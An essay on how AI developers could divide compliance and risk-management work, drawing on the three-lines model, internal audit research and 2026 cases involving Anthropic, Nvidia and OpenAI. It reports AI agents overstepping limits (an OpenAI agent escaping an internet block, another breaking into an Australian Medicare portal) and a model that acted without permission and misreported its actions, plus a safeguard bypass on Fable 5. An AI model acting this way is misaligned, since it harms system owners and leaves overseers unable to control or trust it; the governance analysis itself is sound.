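On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. The order also covered foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

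The department had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but disagreed that such a narrow bypass justified recalling a model. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. That comparison comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a great deal to lose from the order.

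The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. The order was about nationality, but the known remedy was a better safeguard, so the dispute seems to have really been about how dangerous the model was.

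Lawyers also doubted that the order was legal. The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A chip physically leaves the country, but the user of a hosted model receives only answers, not the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that treating this as the release of technology is "a considerable stretch".

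The department's best reply may be that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Another theory is that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item, but the order covered the models as a whole. One company sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later, so the question may stay open until the department sends another letter.

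Checking lists would not have warned Anthropic's compliance staff about a confidential letter. They could have prepared for one by building a way to separate users by nationality, but that would have required collecting identity documents from a huge number of people. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised Anthropic's customers to look for internal tools that automatically sent requests to the restricted models, since a foreign employee might be using those models without realizing it.

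### Nvidia's compliance chief

Nvidia mainly sells chips, so export controls affect its core business more directly than a model developer's. In a letter about the company's board, Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, cited Justice Department cases alleging that smugglers had diverted Nvidia products to China, some of them through Malaysia and Thailand (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). One case involved $510 million of servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of diversion.

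In November 2026 Nvidia's Huang resigned and then returned, while an independent panel investigated whether foreign intelligence had targeted him. During his absence the board set up a committee on national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026)). When Nvidia reinstated him, it said it would hire a chief compliance officer who would report to the board's governance committee. On 30 November it said the officer would report to both Huang and the board.

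The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns* quotes two outside critics. John Busenbark, a management professor, expects the post to be "more ceremonial than substantive". Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, considers the double reporting line normal but asks which line has the power to hire and fire the compliance chief and set the chief's pay. Balfour's question is the better test of the post, as it is at banks. Nvidia has not explained how the arrangement will work, and Huang's conduct is under investigation, so the board would be wise to keep those powers.

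Nvidia is also hiring a vice president whose team will assess the national security risks of its products, services and customers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. The vice president, whose role is risk management, will also report to Huang. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to use software that verifies where its chips are. Location data could reveal that someone has moved a chip to China, but not who is renting a chip that has stayed in Malaysia.

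### Where judgment enters

Intermediaries such as resellers are difficult because a developer may know a reseller well without knowing who its customers are. The developer can demand the customers' names, but the reseller might leave some out. Staff then have to interpret indirect evidence, such as an account in Kuala Lumpur that is busy only during working hours at a particular Chinese company. No single sign is proof, so someone has to decide how many are enough to cut off the account.

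Owners can also arrange their shares to stay below an ownership threshold. If the Shanghai company sold 11 percent of the Singapore company to its chairman's cousin, its stake would fall from 60 to 49 percent. Neither 50 percent rule would then automatically apply, even if the parent were listed and still chose every director, because both rules depend only on ownership, not control. Anthropic's wording is broader because its 50 percent test is only one example of control. Anthropic's staff could refuse the customer, but they would have to judge whether the cousin was a genuine investor.

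Some lawful customers are dangerous. Ownership checks would not stop a Canadian company with no foreign owners from sending millions of carefully varied questions to distil a model, then publishing the result for anyone to download. A risk manager could recommend limiting the number of questions or looking more closely at the account. A strict ownership rule would also exclude a Chinese-owned translation agency that poses almost no threat. Anthropic did not say how many customers of either kind it expected its rule to affect.

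## How could an AI developer divide the work between the two functions?

A large AI developer would probably do best with two separate functions, each headed by someone who can go to the board without the other's permission. A small one could manage with a single team, as long as one named person checks that the company follows the rules and another judges the risk. Researchers who have proposed structures for AI companies mostly put compliance and risk management side by side in the second line and focus on how that line relates to the others, so their work gives limited help with this choice.

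### Schuett's plan for AI companies

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) set out what seems to have been the first detailed plan for using the three lines model at AI companies. Schuett found no sign that OpenAI, DeepMind or the big technology companies had adopted the model at the time.

Under Schuett's plan, the people who create a risk also have to manage it. A research lead is responsible for the risks of her project, and so are the managers above her, up to the executive who runs research or product development. Schuett advises against giving two executives the final responsibility, because that can dilute it.

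The second line has a risk management team under a chief risk officer, and a legal and compliance team under a chief compliance officer or chief legal officer. Both teams support the researchers and check their work. The chief risk officer is responsible for the whole risk management process and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Schuett thinks compliance staff belong in the second line if they only write legal opinions, but in the first line if they are responsible for making sure the company obeys the law. By this test, a head of trade compliance who decides whether to accept a Chinese-owned customer is running part of the business and belongs in the first line, so somebody else should review those decisions.

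Big technology companies already have risk teams, but these mostly deal with dangers to the company, such as lawsuits. Schuett suggests widening their job to cover harm to society instead of adding a separate AI risk team, which could leave people unsure who was responsible. Smaller labs usually had no risk team or internal auditors, so they would have to appoint people to these roles.

His main argument for the model is that it exposes gaps. Two teams may each assume that the other is watching a danger, and auditors who review the whole arrangement may notice this. He also expects auditors to find practices that look good on paper but don't work, and to give directors information that does not come from the executives they supervise. He admits that the argument is theoretical.

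### The Berkeley profile

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, that includes a shortened version of Schuett's plan. In this version, the head of research leads the first line and reports to the chief executive. The chief risk officer leads the second line and reports to the board or its risk committee. The chief audit executive leads internal audit and reports to the board or its audit committee.

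In this version, compliance staff can report to the chief risk officer, whereas Schuett gives them their own chief. The guide only suggests that developers consider the whole structure, so a developer could choose a different one and still follow the rest of the advice.

The two plans also differ on technical safety researchers. Barrett and colleagues would allow them in the second line, along with the security team. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid this, because these teams rarely see risk management as their job. A second line without safety researchers may have nobody who can find a flaw in a biology evaluation, but if they are included, one of them may have built the filter that the second line is supposed to question.

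A developer could divide the researchers by task. Those who build safeguards would stay in the first line, and a smaller group that judges whether the safeguards are good enough would move to the risk function. The Berkeley guide similarly repeats American government advice to separate the management of AI development from the management of testing.

### Hiring internal auditors

Both plans rely on internal auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine four choices a developer would face in setting up an audit team. They wrote the paper partly with Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice in mind.

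| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, or the company's governance | Audits of the model give the most direct evidence but go out of date fastest |
| Who does it | Employees, a mix of employees and outsiders, or an outside firm | Outsiders look more independent, but the company has to share more secrets |
| How often | Yearly, every three or six months, on demand, or continuously | More current findings take up more of the audited teams' time or need costly automation |
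| What auditors see | Organization charts, procedures, interviews and incident records, or technical data | Auditors who see less can vouch for less, but wide access makes leaks more likely |

An audit of the model might test whether an evaluation accurately measures the model's capabilities. This requires specialists, who are scarce, and can delay a release. Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as logging, incident response and access to unreleased models, and ordinary security auditors can do much of the work. Governance audits cost the least, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

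Developers should probably start with the surrounding systems. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms and the test machines with an open internet connection were both faults in these systems, and an auditor could have found them without understanding biology or machine learning.

Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Only the company's own auditors then need to see the most sensitive material. A developer with no audit experience could start with an outside firm, as the British bank Monzo did before it moved most of the work in-house between 2018 and 2024.

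High-risk areas in other industries usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major AI releases, so a developer might release three models between annual audits. They suggest adding automated checks of logs and access controls, as well as rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident.

The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors, because an auditor who can copy a model's weights is a security risk. Companies can limit this risk with isolated rooms and timed sessions. OpenAI let the evaluation organization Apollo Research read some of two models' private reasoning under similar limits. If a company refuses access, its auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

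### Three designs

A developer has three main options: a joint function, two functions under a shared executive, or two functions whose heads have separate access to the board. Auditors can test almost any arrangement of compliance and risk management, so the need for auditing doesn't determine which one to choose.

| | Joint function | Shared executive | Separate routes to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
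| Expertise | The same people do both jobs, and few are good at both | Specialists in each job, who can easily share files | Specialists in each job, who may share less |
| Independence | Staff may check compliance with decisions they advised on | The executive can tone down either report | The board hears from both heads directly |
| Speed | Fastest | Fast, because one person settles disputes | Slowest when a dispute reaches the board |
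| Cost | Lowest | More staff | More staff, another senior post, and some duplicated questions |
| Disagreement | The team may settle it without leaving a record | The executive settles it, and the board may never hear | The chief executive or the board settles it after hearing both sides |

A joint function could make important findings easy to miss. In the hypothetical release case, the company had tested its model without the tools it planned to release. One officer might write a single report that calls the release compliant and mentions the tools on page four. The chief executive would have to read closely to notice that the model might be over the threshold. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for giving easily measured tasks to a separate worker also counts against a joint function.

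If the compliance officer and the risk manager report to the same executive, that executive can settle disagreements between them quickly. But an executive who has promised a launch date might send the board the compliance officer's approval and hold back the risk manager's objection on the grounds that it needs further study. This is more likely if the executive also runs research, as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety does.

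Separate reporting lines make it much harder for one executive to keep an objection from the board, but they don't give the board two chances to hear every warning. If the risk manager keeps quiet about a problem with the tools, the compliance officer's report won't cover it either, because nobody has broken a rule. The head of each function should therefore be free to raise concerns about the other's area.

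This design's slower pace is a bigger problem in an accident than before a planned release, when the company usually has a few days to argue. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A board committee could hardly have met in that time, so under any of the designs, the people running the training need the authority to stop it themselves.

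Separate routes are worth the extra cost at a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. At a start-up with 40 employees, four extra compliance and risk staff would be a tenth of the workforce, so a joint function with an outside auditor makes more sense. A shared executive is a reasonable compromise if that person runs neither research nor products and both heads may go to the board without the executive. A company that meets the second condition has already adopted most of the separate-routes design.

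### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read parts of the server's program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

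OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

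The timing of the notice looks like a matter of judgment. California's reporting duty probably did not apply, since the breach injured nobody. The EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies to reports to the AI Office, not to the victim. OpenAI may have had its own rule, in which case either the rule allowed a four-week wait or somebody broke it.

The security team wrote the email, but that does not show who chose the date. The team may have wanted to finish its investigation first, or lawyers or executives may have delayed the notice. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the breach and accepted that it should have shared its initial findings sooner, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë*.

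A firm deadline for notification would have helped more than a new organizational structure. If OpenAI had given its staff three days after confirming an intrusion by its models to notify the system's owner, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August. A developer could enforce such a rule under any of the three designs, but a separate compliance officer would have the least reason to wait, because she would not need to understand the whole incident before sending a first notice. She could also go to the board if an executive told her to hold the notice.

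Compliance alone would still have left a gap, because an officer who checked only that the email was sent would have missed that nobody had read it. A risk manager would have cared whether the agency knew its portal was vulnerable, and might have telephoned. The rule could close this gap by requiring staff to keep trying until a named person at the other organization replies.

The more important decision came before the breach, when somebody at OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet. A reporting deadline could not have prevented that decision, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the breach. A risk manager with a say over internal agents might have asked for tighter limits or faster monitoring.

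### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It also did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the Wall Street Journal's original report did not identify those evaluations.

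Jain's mention of a "bar" could refer to a fixed pass mark or to a general standard, but the rest of the explanation sounds more like judgment. Jain described safety and alignment as a matter of trade-offs, and Mint reports that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would persist in something nobody had authorized. The Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for deception, so it probably did not require OpenAI to shelve the model.

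Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. If OpenAI followed its usual procedure under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the chief executive or his delegate decided. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without a regulator.

A compliance officer could have reached the same result with a rule that no model may do worse than its predecessor on the main safety tests. That rule would be easy to check, but its standard would depend on how safe the predecessor was. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. A new model could do no worse than Astra and still be dangerous. The rule might also block a model that was slightly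 worse on one test but much safer overall.

This episode is weak evidence for choosing among the three designs, because the company accepted the bad news. Safety staff in a joint function could have delivered it just as well. Separate routes to the board would have mattered if the executives had wanted to go ahead. They had some reason to, because the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

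Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should have the power to make it, given the money at stake and the chance that competitors will be less careful. Better internal organization cannot fully resolve this objection, because all three designs leave the final decision with the company's executives or directors.

### Objections to the three lines model

Extra layers of oversight can make it unclear who is responsible. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's summary of this common complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A researcher may take less care because she expects the risk team to catch her mistakes, while the risk team assumes she has done her own checks. Companies can reduce this danger by naming one person who decides on each release and recording who must check what. They cannot remove it, since any later check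 may make people less careful.

The model may also suit a bank's settled rules better than a new technology. Schuett reports Arndorfer and Minto's criticism that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the people they oversee. At an AI developer, the methods may change before the staff have learned them. This is a serious problem for compliance, because officers can only check work against written rules, but less so for risk management. A risk manager doesn't need to be the company's best researcher to ask why a team tested a model without its tools.

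There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in which three quarters said their organizations followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He argues that its effect probably depends on how a company implements it. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to disprove, because supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

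Researchers also object that oversight takes scarce experts away from making models safer. A developer with 100 safety researchers that moves five into risk management loses 5 percent of its safety research. Separating the functions keeps this loss small, because compliance officers can do most of the work on deadlines, signatures and filings while the five researchers spend their time on judgments that need their knowledge. In a joint function, the researchers would probably end up doing paperwork as well. The developer could also rotate researchers through the risk function for a year at a time, as long as nobody reviews their own recent work.

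The second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Risk managers and compliance officers should therefore be able to open evaluation logs and incident records themselves, instead of asking the research team for a summary.

### Dividing the work on one release

The company in the invented release case could divide the work as follows, assuming it has two functions with separate routes to the board.

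| Task | Who does it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Risk managers and evaluation scientists draft it, the compliance officer checks that it is lawful and clear, and the board approves it | The threshold, the reasons for it, and the events that require a new test |
| Test the model | The evaluation team | The model version, tools, safeguards and results |
| Check the rule | The compliance officer | A pass, a breach, or a note that the rule is unclear |
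| Object when the release meets every rule | The head of risk management, on her own initiative or after a concern from any employee | The danger, the evidence, and what would resolve the objection |
| Decide | The chief executive | The decision, the reasons, and a reply to any objection |
| Review the process later | Internal audit | Whether each person did the job, and whether the process was good enough |

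The chief executive may overrule the head of risk's objection to a release but may not waive a rule. Only the board can change a rule, which it must do before the release, and it cannot excuse the company from a legal duty. An objection delays the release for up to ten working days, which gives the head of risk time to gather evidence but not a permanent veto. If the chief executive overrules her, the board's risk committee receives an explanation from each of them before the release, so it can still intervene. The company also records the releases it refuses or postpones, so that auditors can see whether objections ever succeed.

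In May, the compliance officer again finds that the release meets every rule. The risk manager points out that the January test did not include the tools, and the head of risk files an objection. The evaluation team uses the ten days to repeat the full test with the tools switched on.

If the model scores 55 percent, it is over the threshold of 50, and the compliance officer can insist on the stronger safeguards that the framework requires. If it scores 45, she passes it again. The head of risk may still object, because a more skilful tester might get a higher score, and the chief executive then has to decide and explain the decision. With either score, the risk manager drafts a new clause that requires a full test whenever a model gains tools. Once the board approves the clause, the compliance officer can catch the next case herself by reading the list of changes to the model.
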